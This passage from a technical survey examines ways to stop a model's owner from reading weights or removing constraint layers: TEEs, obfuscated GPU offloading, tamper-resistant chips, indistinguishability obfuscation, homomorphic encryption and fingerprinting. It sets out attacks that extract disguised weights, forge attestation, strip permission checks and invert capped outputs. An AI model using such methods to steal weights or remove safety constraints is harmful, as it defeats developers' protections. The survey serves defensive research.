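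Many phones contain Arm processors with TrustZone, which divides the device into an ordinary part and a secure part. In *TZ-LLM*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran whole language models in the secure part. Llama 3 8B takes up 8 gigabytes with 8-bit weights, and phones have at most 24, so the secure part cannot reserve that much memory permanently. But for each request, claiming the memory, loading the weights and decrypting them could delay the first token by 11.6 seconds.

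TZ-LLM reduces the delay by loading and decrypting the next weights while the processor is still using the current ones. It can do this because the operations in the computational graph run in a known order. The secure part also takes turns with the ordinary part in using the phone's AI accelerator, through a driver of about 1,000 lines of code, compared with over 60,000 for the usual one. A shorter driver is likely to have fewer flaws, and a flaw in the secure part's code could expose the weights.

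The table compares protected and unprotected speeds. The researchers tested TZ-LLM on a small development board, where the protected and unprotected versions used the same method of loading weights in advance.

| Hardware | Model | Output speed lost | Extra wait for first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four B200 GPUs | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights) | 1.5% | – |
| Eight B200 GPUs | MiniMax-M2.7 | About 3% | – |
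| One H100 GPU | Mistral-7B | 15% | 22% |
| One H100 GPU | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17% | 28% |
| Arm board with TrustZone | Several, including Llama 3 8B | 1.3–4.9% | 5.2–28.3% |

These figures show that speed is no longer a serious obstacle, but they don't measure security. Asad and Grunseid explicitly assumed that the protection works, and TZ-LLM excludes physical attacks from its threat model because TrustZone does not encrypt memory.

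### Sending disguised weights to an ordinary GPU

Many devices have a TEE but no protected GPU. *Partitioned* designs are meant to use an ordinary GPU without exposing the weights to the device's owner. The TEE performs light operations such as normalization, and the GPU performs the heavy ones, which mostly multiply an input $X$ by a table of weights $W$. The TEE gives the GPU a disguised table $\widetilde W$, the GPU returns $X\widetilde W$, and the TEE converts this to $XW$.

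Adding a full table of random numbers $R$ would hide $W$ well. But the TEE would then have to subtract $XR$, which takes as much work to compute as $XW$ itself, so using the GPU would save nothing. Designers need disguises that are cheap to undo. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, identify four in published designs. The table applies each to

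$$X=(1,\,1),\qquad W=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad XW=(4,\,6)$$

| Disguise | Table on the GPU | GPU returns | How the TEE recovers (4, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation: reorder the columns | $\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\4&3\end{pmatrix}$ | (6, 4) | Swaps the numbers back |
| Scaling: multiply each column by a secret number, here 10 and 0.5 | $\begin{pmatrix}10&1\\30&2\end{pmatrix}$ | (40, 3) | Divides by 10 and 0.5 |
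| Sparse mask: change a few entries, here adding 7 to one | $\begin{pmatrix}8&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}$ | (11, 6) | Subtracts (7, 0) |
| Low-rank mask: add the product of two thin tables, here a column (1, 2) and a row (5, −1) | $\begin{pmatrix}6&1\\13&2\end{pmatrix}$ | (19, 3) | Multiplies $X$ by the column to get 3, then subtracts 3 × (5, −1) |

The low-rank mask changes every entry of $W$ but is still easy to undo, because its thin tables, like those of a LoRA adapter, contain far fewer numbers than $W$.

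Designers can also combine the disguises. Zhou and colleagues prove that every efficient combination of the four has the form

$$\widetilde W=(W+S+L)\,D\,\Pi$$

where $S$ is a sparse mask, $L$ a low-rank mask, $D$ a scaling and $\Pi$ a permutation. An attack on this general form therefore threatens all the designs built from these disguises.

Zhou and colleagues found that the general form leaks because each disguise leaves much of $W$'s structure intact. Scaling the column (3, 4) to (30, 40) changes its length but not its direction, and permutation changes only the column's position. A sparse mask leaves most entries unchanged, and a low-rank mask affects only a few of the many directions in which a column can point. The hidden model is usually a fine-tuned version of a public one, so an attacker can compare the remaining structure with the public model's weights. Some designs change the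 disguise regularly for extra security, but several disguised versions of the same weights can reveal more than a single version does.

The researchers tested five published designs and the general form on BERT-Base, ViT-Base and two small Qwen2.5 models, which have between 86 million and 1.5 billion weights. The attacker knew the public starting model and had at most 1% of the training data for the task. All the tests involved classifying text or images. On average, the copies were about 90% accurate, compared with 91% for copies made from undisguised weights and 62.5% for copies made without any access to the hidden weights.

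A close copy defeats the purpose of the TEE even if it doesn't match the original number for number, because its weights are readable.

Zhou and colleagues propose a replacement that mixes columns with one another and rows with one another. The same attack on this disguise produced copies that averaged 62% accuracy, no better than those made without the hidden weights. But the researchers did not adapt the attack to the new disguise, and they claim no general guarantee of security. Their prototype was also slow, taking about 900 milliseconds to run one layer of BERT-Base. The GPU's calculations took only 5 milliseconds, and the rest was spent disguising the data, moving it and recovering the results.

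Amulet avoids most of that traffic. Its TEE disguises the whole model once, and each request then needs only two exchanges, one to disguise the input and one to recover the output. Mao and colleagues report that requests take 2.8–4.8 times as long as on an unprotected model, but that running everything in the TEE would take eight to nine times as long as Amulet. They also give a proof that the disguised model reveals nothing about the original weights. Zhou and colleagues did not test their attack on Amulet, so it is not evidence against Amulet.

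Hiding the weights in a partitioned design does not by itself keep the graph fixed, because the owner controls the GPU and could alter what it returns. Zhou and colleagues assume an attacker who observes but does not tamper. A cap that the TEE applies to the final output would still hold after tampering, because the TEE can cap any number it receives. A constraint that the GPU computes would hold only if the TEE also checked the GPU's calculations, which it could do with the random test for $Y=XW$ described earlier.

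### Attacks by someone with access to the machine

In 2025, two groups of researchers showed that people with physical access to current servers could cheaply break their trusted execution environments (TEEs). KU Leuven announced that its researchers and colleagues in Birmingham had extracted protected data from Intel and AMD systems with a device costing less than €50. Their attack, Battering RAM, exploits the connection between the processor and its memory. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers had broken AMD's protections a year earlier with $10 of equipment. Intel and AMD fixed that problem with software updates, but KU Leuven says the new weakness is in the hardware.

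TEE.fail, disclosed in October 2025, did more damage to attestation. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Poster*, report that they built their equipment for under $1,000, although earlier work had priced such a set-up at about $170,000. They extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines and could use them to produce valid statements about programs that no TEE was protecting. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation for confidential GPUs while running the work on unprotected ones.

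A forged statement defeats the procedure for releasing keys. The developer's server receives the approved measurement with a valid signature, so it sends the decryption key to a machine whose owner can read everything on it.

Both attacks exploit the way server processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text, so an observer can recognise repetitions. Intel's earlier TEEs for personal computers did not have this weakness, but they could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel changed the encryption to support up to a terabyte, the kind of capacity large models need. Intel has indicated that it cannot change the encryption in existing processors with an update.

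The manufacturers do not treat these attacks as failures of their products. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD plans no fix for Battering RAM or TEE.fail for the same reason, according to its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) and *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), respectively. However, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates from December 2025 against a different physical attack, even though AMD also considers that attack out of scope.

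This policy makes sense for cloud computing, where a customer trusts the cloud company to guard its buildings but wants protection from the company's software and from other tenants. It is a poor fit for a developer who wants to stop a machine's owner from changing a model's graph, because the owner can open the machine at any time.

Some attacks use only software. Tom's Hardware describes one from 2026, called Fabricked, that gives whoever runs an AMD server access to protected memory and can forge attestation reports. The researchers say it worked every time. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows that software alone can also extract the root secret behind the attestation keys of one generation of AMD server processors.

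### Proving where a machine is

Since new encryption hardware is not expected soon, developers of TEE systems have started to check who controls a machine as well as what it runs. In Sakurai's TEE Anchor, an organisation such as a cloud company signs a certificate for the identification number of each of its processors. Before releasing a key, a server checks the usual attestation and confirms that the processor's number appears in one of these certificates. The extra check takes about five milliseconds. A forged attestation from a machine outside the organisation fails because the manufacturer's certificate ties each attestation key to one processor.

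AMD offers a similar scheme for cloud companies, and Intel has one for the owners of its processors. All of these schemes assume that nobody at the certified organisation will attack the hardware. They can therefore work when a hospital rents protected machines from a cloud company, because the hospital cannot reach the hardware. The developer can keep the weights from the cloud company's software, and both the developer and the hospital can use attestation to check which graph is running. If the hospital keeps the machine on its own premises, however, a certificate shows only that the hospital has it. The developer then has to trust the hospital not to tamper with it, even though the TEE was supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

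### Tamper-resistant chips and models built into silicon

A more ambitious approach would physically protect the hardware from its owner. In 2025, James Petrie and colleagues proposed *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees* (FlexHEG) for AI chips. A sealed enclosure would detect attempts to open it and erase the chip's secrets or disable the chip. A separate processor inside the enclosure would check the chip's work and block anything that broke a set of rules. Authorised parties could update the rules, so governments could, for example, use the same hardware to enforce an agreement on large training runs.

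FlexHEG is only a proposal. Its simplest rule for preserving a structural guarantee would be a list of approved program measurements. A rule that detected a missing constraint from the chip's arithmetic would be much harder to write, because many different graphs compute the same function. Anyone who gained the power to update the rules could approve a graph without the constraint. The rules would also apply only to new chips, so people could still run published weights on the GPUs they already have.

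In February 2026 the start-up Taalas announced a more rigid design, a chip with Llama 3.1 8B's weights and operations fixed in its circuits. Taalas did this to make the model faster and cheaper to run, and it reported about 17,000 tokens per second for a single user. The chip still accepts LoRA adapters, so its owner can change the model's behaviour.

Owners could not use software to delete an operation from such a circuit. If a manufacturer built a cap into the end of the circuit, the cap would hold for every adapter. This would achieve little with Llama, because the same weights are available as an ordinary download. A manufacturer could use a secret model instead, but the chip would physically contain the weights, and a well-equipped laboratory might be able to read them. The manufacturer also could not correct a mistake after the sale. If a built-in maximum dose turned out to be too high,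 the hospital would need a new chip.

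## Obfuscated and encrypted models

A machine's owner can attack trusted hardware, so a developer might prefer to rely on mathematics alone and publish the model in a form that runs on any computer but that nobody can usefully alter. *Obfuscation* transforms a program so that it still runs but nobody can usefully read or separate its inner workings. *Homomorphic encryption* lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them.

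*OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024), short for "open-access, monetizable and loyal", considers obfuscation and encryption as ways to publish a model that anyone can download but that works properly only on requests its owner has approved. The main aim is to let owners charge for each use and enforce their terms. But anyone who holds a copy of the model can cut out an approval check, as they can many constraint layers.

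### A check that anyone can remove

In the simplest design, the user computes $h(x)$, a short string tied to the input $x$, and sends it to the owner. If the owner approves, they sign the string with a secret key, and the signature serves as the permission $p$. The published program is

$$M_{\text{oml}}(x,p)=M(x)\ \text{ if } p \text{ is a valid signature of } h(x),\qquad \text{nothing otherwise}$$

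Anyone can check a digital signature, but only someone with the secret key can produce one. Someone who has the model but not the key therefore cannot forge a permission, but they do not need one, because they can find and delete the step that checks the signature, which leaves the unprotected model $M$.

Even a check that nobody could delete would help the owner collect payment more than it would help prevent harmful use. If $h(x)$ hides the input, the owner can limit who uses the model and how often, but cannot see what they ask. If the owner must read the input to refuse harmful requests, a hospital would again be sending its records to another company. Cheng and colleagues list both privacy and the enforcement of ethical rules among OML's benefits, but a simple permission scheme cannot fully provide both.

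### Weaving the check into the model

As a remedy, Cheng and colleagues propose entangling the check with the model's own calculations, so that deleting it would destroy what the model has learned. In their software version, the developer feeds the result of the check into many parts of the graph, such as the attention layers, and a request without a valid permission gets a degraded answer. The developer then shuffles blocks of code, adds code that does nothing and disguises constants.

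Suppose the check produces a number $\alpha$, which is 1 for a valid permission and 0 otherwise, and each of 32 layers multiplies its result by $\alpha$. Deleting $\alpha$ from the program would stop it from running, but the holder can keep all 32 multiplications and set $\alpha$ to 1 permanently. The design works only if the holder cannot find where the program computes $\alpha$. Cheng and colleagues list this kind of tampering as a threat, and they accept that software obfuscation has no proven security and that a dedicated attacker could reverse-engineer it. Its advantage is that it barely slows the model down.

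To define what a secure version would have to achieve, they set two requirements:

- *Extraction resistance.* The attacker receives the published model and up to $N$ permissions, and produces a model $M'$ that needs no permission. The attacker wins if $M'$ gives nearly the same answer as $M$ on a new, randomly chosen input.
- *Forgery resistance.* The attacker receives the same things and then sees a new input. They win if they can produce a permission that makes the published model answer it almost as well as $M$ would.

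A scheme meets a requirement if no attacker with a given amount of time can win with a probability above a stated bound. For extraction, that bound cannot be arbitrarily small, because an attacker could submit an unrelated open-weight model as $M'$ and win whenever the two models happened to agree.

### What obfuscation can guarantee

Ideally, an obfuscated program would reveal only what people could learn by sending it inputs and reading the outputs. It would be as opaque as a closed API but would run on the holder's own machine. In 2001, Barak and colleagues proved that no method can achieve this for every program. *Obfuscation* (2026) summarises the central idea, which is that someone who has a program's code can give that code to the program as input.

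For example, suppose a program contains three secret numbers, $a$, $b$ and $s$. It returns $b$ when given $a$, returns $s$ when given the code of any program that turns $a$ into $b$, and returns 0 otherwise. Someone who can only send queries would have to guess $a$, which is hopeless if $a$ is long. Someone who has the code, however well disguised, can feed the program to itself and receive $s$. (A full proof also has to deal with programs that cannot accept inputs as long as their own code.) The result rules out a method of ideal obfuscation that works for every program, but because such programs are contrived, it does not rule out ideal obfuscation of a particular language model.

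Barak and colleagues also defined a weaker goal, *indistinguishability obfuscation* (iO). Take any two programs $C_0$ and $C_1$ of the same size that give the same output for every input, such as one that computes $x^2-1$ and one that computes $(x-1)(x+1)$. Then nobody with realistic computing power can tell

$$i\mathcal{O}(C_0)\quad\text{from}\quad i\mathcal{O}(C_1)$$

*Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025) describes a simple but impractically slow way to do this. The developer lists all circuits of the program's size in a fixed order and publishes the first one that computes the same function. Both programs above would produce the same circuit, so it would not reveal which one the developer started with.

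An efficient method took much longer to find. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) gave the first construction whose security follows from the difficulty of problems cryptographers had already studied extensively. "Efficient" here means the running time grows as some power of the program's size, which can still be far too long in practice.

### Would iO protect a model?

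Cheng and colleagues claim in their second theorem that, if iO exists for the relevant models, applying it to the simple program with the signature check would meet both requirements. The part about forgery is sound because obfuscation leaves the program's outputs unchanged, so a useful answer still requires a valid signature.

The extraction proof has a gap because it relies on the assumption that there is an equivalent program in which nobody can separate the check from the model. If such a program exists, a holder who could cut the check out of the obfuscated simple program but not out of the obfuscated inseparable one could distinguish the two, which iO rules out.

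The assumption matters because, in the slow method above, the first circuit on the list could keep the model and the check in separate blocks. The method would still satisfy the definition of iO, but a holder could remove the check.

Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) guarantees nothing about programs that differ on even one input. The proof therefore cannot directly compare the published model with one that never answers the attacker's new input, because the two differ when someone supplies a valid permission for that input.

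iO does provide the best protection available. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) cites a proof by Goldwasser and Rothblum that, for efficient obfuscation methods, iO is equivalent to "best-possible" obfuscation, which reveals no more than any other program of the same size that computes the same function. So if some version of a model with a built-in check or constraint layer resists extraction, the obfuscated version does too.

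### The largest programs obfuscated so far

Cryptographers measure a scheme's strength by a number $\lambda$, typically 100 or 120, where breaking the scheme takes about $2^\lambda$ steps. According to *Obfuscation*, the running time of the most rigorous iO schemes grows faster than $\lambda^{10}$, so doubling $\lambda$ makes them over 1,000 times slower. *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026) estimates that running one would take longer than the lifetime of the universe.

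*Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) removes one of the worst bottlenecks in iO. Earlier schemes had to nest a slow encryption inside itself for every bit of the input, and Diamond iO uses matrix multiplications instead. The researchers estimate that this makes that part of the work at least $2^{118}$ times faster. It now accounts for less than $10^{-31}$ percent of the total running time, and almost all the rest goes to steps they did not eliminate. They still describe iO as "far from practical", and their scheme relies on a new assumption that others have had little time to attack.

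Some of the same researchers work on Machina iO, an Ethereum Foundation project to implement the scheme. *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?* reports that obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take over six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. Four bits allow only 16 inputs, so anyone could copy such a program by running it 16 times and recording the outputs. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens needs 17 bits to represent a single token.

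Even this small program was only a partial implementation. According to Suegami's *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop* (2025), it hid only a key rather than the whole program, supported only linear operations under encryption, and may have used settings too weak to be secure. The project's roadmap, PSE's *Machina iO*, scheduled programs with at least 64 input bits for the third quarter of 2026 and describes them as the first too large to copy into a table. In July 2026, *Obfuscation (Part II)* still described Diamond iO as infeasible to run.

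Local mixing, a different approach, already handles 64-bit inputs, but the evidence for its security is weaker. *Towards General-Purpose Program Obfuscation via Local Mixing*, by Canetti, Chamon and colleagues, proposes the method, which rewrites a program as a long sequence of reversible logic gates, then repeatedly replaces small groups of gates with different groups that do the same thing. This resembles the re-parameterizations described earlier, except that the aim is to make the structure unrecognizable.

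*Obfuscation (Part III)* (2026) calls local mixing "a wild and risky bet" because no proof connects its security to a well-studied mathematical problem. Researchers can only attack it and repair the weaknesses they find, as they did for decades with ordinary encryption. One implementation, Obfustopia, came with a $10,000 reward for breaking a randomly generated program with 64-bit inputs and outputs. *Breaking the $10,000 iO Bounty* describes a successful attack on that program, but the attack does not show that every version of local mixing is insecure.

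A language model also needs far more operations than these programs contain. Multiplying even two 8-bit numbers takes a few hundred logic gates, so Llama 3 8B's roughly 8 billion multiplications per token take over a trillion gates. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* describes early obfuscation methods that produced programs whose size grew as the fifth power of the original's size or faster. At the fifth power, the obfuscated version of a 1,000-gate program would have a size of about $10^{15}$ times some constant. In the best recent theory, the obfuscated program's size depends only on the secret part, but a language model's secret part would include billions of weights.

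Mukhopadhyay (2025) concludes that practical iO has "remained out of reach" and proposes using hardware to achieve it, which would again require trusting the hardware.

### Calculating with encrypted weights

Homomorphic encryption is slow too, but researchers have already run language models with it. A small example with single bits shows how it works. Let the secret key be 101. To encrypt a bit $m$, choose random whole numbers $r$ and $q$ and compute

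$$m+2r+101q$$

Decrypting the result means dividing it by 101 and looking at the remainder. The bit is 1 if the remainder is odd and 0 if it is even.

With $r=3$ and $q=7$, the bit 1 becomes 714. With $r=2$ and $q=5$, another 1 becomes 510. Someone without the key can multiply these to get 364,140. The key-holder divides that by 101, gets a remainder of 35, which is odd, and reads a 1. This is correct because $1\times1=1$. Adding the two encrypted numbers gives 1,224, which leaves a remainder of 12. This is even, so the key-holder reads a 0, which is correct if a bit records only whether a sum is odd or even. These two operations and a constant 1 are enough to build any logic circuit.

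The remainders grow with every step. Multiplying by 510 again should still give 1, but the remainder is now $35\times5=175$, which is more than 101. Subtracting 101 leaves 74, so the key-holder reads a 0. Practical schemes use far larger numbers and can refresh the encrypted values before this happens. This step, called *bootstrapping*, is usually the slowest part.

In Cheng and colleagues' version, the owner publishes the graph and the encrypted weights but keeps the key. The holder encrypts an input, runs the graph and gets an encrypted answer, which the owner decrypts if the holder has a valid permission. The weights stay secret even though the holder does nearly all the computing. But the holder can't read any answer until the owner decrypts it, so the holder depends on the owner much as a customer depends on the provider of a closed API.

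This arrangement doesn't by itself keep the graph fixed either. The holder can compute anything with the encrypted weights, including a different graph $B$ without the constraint layer, and ask the owner to decrypt the result. They could even send one of the encrypted weights and claim it is an answer. The owner therefore needs a proof that the encrypted answer came from graph $A$, like the proofs a closed API could give its customers. Cheng and colleagues make such a proof optional. If the constraint is a simple cap on the output, the owner could instead apply it after decrypting.

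### A sigmoid that can return −17.8

Encryption can also break a structural guarantee by accident. Fast systems for language models use a scheme called CKKS, which can only add and multiply approximate numbers. Engineers have to replace every other operation with a polynomial. For a sigmoid, a simple choice is

$$\sigma(z)\approx\tfrac12+\tfrac z4-\tfrac{z^3}{48}$$

At $z=1$ this gives 0.729, close to the true value of 0.731. At $z=10$ it gives $-17.8$, although a sigmoid is never negative. A more complicated polynomial would be accurate over a wider range, but every non-constant polynomial eventually leaves the interval from 0 to 1.

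*An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets the range for each polynomial by measuring the numbers that occur on sample texts. It adds safety margins and checks because future inputs could produce numbers outside that range. A developer who relied on a sigmoid as a constraint layer would have to either prove a limit on the sigmoid's input or use a slower scheme that can compute an exact cap.

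### Current speeds for encrypted models

*updates on heir homomorphic encryption* (2026) measures the speed of a very small model with two matrix multiplications and two sigmoids, much like the 26-weight network at the start. The model normally runs in 0.5 milliseconds, but took about 4,000 times as long on encrypted inputs. The test excluded network delays and set-up, and the model was too small to need bootstrapping.

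Fan and colleagues took 366 seconds to process 128 tokens of input under encryption with Llama 3 8B on one H100 GPU. An earlier method, which they adapted to the same model, took 1,652 seconds. Without encryption, the same calculation should take roughly a hundredth of a second, so encryption slows it by a factor of tens of thousands, which is within the range of 1,000 to 100,000 that Cheng and colleagues give.

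Fan and colleagues encrypt only the user's text, because they aim to protect users from the server. The server holds the weights in readable form. Protecting the weights from the person running the model would take more computation and much more storage. With the settings in *Cachemir* (2026), a full-size encrypted block holds 32,768 numbers in about 29 megabytes, or about 880 bytes per number. At that rate, 8 billion encrypted weights would fill about 7 terabytes instead of 16 gigabytes. Engineers could reduce the total by using smaller blocks where a calculation has few steps left.

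Generating text adds another difficulty, because a language model normally looks up each token it chooses in a table before it can continue. *Traveling Salesman-Based Token Ordering Improves Stability in Homomorphically Encrypted Language Models* (2025) points out that under encryption the software cannot read the chosen token, so it cannot look it up directly. Either the key-holder must decrypt every token, or the software must do the lookup with encrypted numbers. *Cachemir* speeds up text generation by reusing encrypted results from earlier tokens. *TurboFHE* (November 2026) divides the work automatically among several GPUs, but still calls encrypted inference "computationally intensive and memory demanding".

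### A small obfuscated gatekeeper

Obfuscation and homomorphic encryption could compensate for each other's weaknesses. *Scalable Private World Computer via Root iO* (Suegami and Bottazzi, 2025) proposes a design for private computing on a blockchain in which homomorphic encryption does the heavy calculation and one small obfuscated program handles decryption.

A developer could adapt this to a language model. The holder would run the encrypted weights in graph $A$ and produce a short proof that they had done so correctly. The obfuscated program would contain the decryption key and decrypt the answer only if it could verify the proof, so an answer computed by graph $B$ would stay encrypted. Nobody would have to approve each request, and the structural guarantees of $A$ would hold even on a machine that the holder fully controlled.

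This is the most promising way for a developer to give a model away without letting people change its graph, but nobody can build it yet. Suegami and Bottazzi still need practical ways to prove that someone did an encrypted calculation correctly, and to check that proof inside their form of obfuscation. Even a short proof contains over a thousand bits, and the Machina iO experiment handled four. Homomorphic encryption would also still slow down the holder's use of the model.

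### What ideal obfuscation would leave open

Suppose a developer overcame all these obstacles and published a perfectly opaque model. The holder could still process its outputs afterwards, as the customer of a closed API can. The dose model described earlier computes $10\,\sigma(z)$, so its output always stays below 10 mg. But a sigmoid is easy to reverse. If the output is $y$, then

$$z=\log\frac{y}{10-y}$$

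From an output of 9.53, the holder can work out that $z$ is about 3. The holder's own code can then compute a dose from $z$ with any other formula, such as $4z$, which gives 12 mg. The holder has effectively removed the constraint layer without opening the program. A hard cap that replaces every larger number with 10 would hide more, because the holder cannot recover the original number from an output of 10.

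The holder could also copy the model from its answers. The lender's model from the earlier example has two weights. If the holder asks for the scores of $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the model returns 2.01 and 0.50, which are its weights. The holder can then use them without the exponential, which removes the guarantee.

Cheng and colleagues' first theorem is that no scheme is perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited permitted answers. If there are finitely many inputs, the attacker can record the answer to each. Otherwise, they can fit a model to more and more examples so that its error approaches zero. The theorem has little practical effect on its own, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{640}$ possible texts of 128 tokens.

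Their third theorem gives a number of answers that is enough. It assumes that the attacker knows a family of models that includes the original, receives answers to random inputs and can find the member of the family that fits them best. Let $d$ measure how flexible the family is. Then the copy's average squared error is at most $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if the number of answers satisfies

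$$N\ \ge\ C\,\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where $C$ is a constant. Halving the tolerated error quadruples this number.

For large neural networks, $d$ is typically at least as large as the number of weights. With 8 billion weights, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $C=1$, the formula gives 800 billion answers. People who distil models need far fewer, because they start from a capable model of their own and want a useful copy, not a nearly exact one. Cheng and colleagues conclude that an owner must keep $N$ below a limit of this form. Staying below the limit is necessary but does not make the model safe, since a cleverer attacker may need fewer answers.

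An obfuscated program cannot by itself limit how many answers it gives because, as *Obfuscation* notes, a program cannot prevent people from copying it. If it stopped after 1,000 answers, the holder could start a fresh copy and get 1,000 more. Even with perfect obfuscation, a developer who wants to limit copying therefore needs a gatekeeper outside the program to keep count, such as the owner who signs the permissions.

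### Detecting misuse afterwards

Cheng and colleagues' working system, OML 1.0, is designed to detect unreported use of a model, not to prevent unauthorized use. The owner fine-tunes the model to give a secret response to each of many secret prompts, called *fingerprints*, and publishes the weights in the ordinary way. A company that wants to offer the model to the public signs a licence, leaves a deposit and agrees to report every request. Inspectors pose as customers and send some of the secret prompts. If the model gives the secret response and the company has not reported the request, the company loses its deposit.

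If a company leaves a fraction $\alpha$ of requests unreported, the chance that it escapes $n$ such tests is

$$(1-\alpha)^n$$

If a tenth of requests go unreported, the chance of escaping detection in 50 tests is about 0.5%. Cheng and colleagues found that a model with about 7 billion weights could learn around 1,000 fingerprints with almost no loss of accuracy. In models with up to about 2,000 fingerprints, at least half of the fingerprints survived fine-tuning on ordinary instructions. If exactly half survived and the inspectors did not know which, the chance of escaping detection in 50 tests would rise to about 8%.

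Fingerprints are learned properties, so a determined holder could try to train them away. Inspectors can only test services they can reach, so they would miss someone who runs the model privately. Fingerprints also don't reveal changes to the graph, so a company could remove a constraint layer from the end of the model, report every request honestly and still pass every test.
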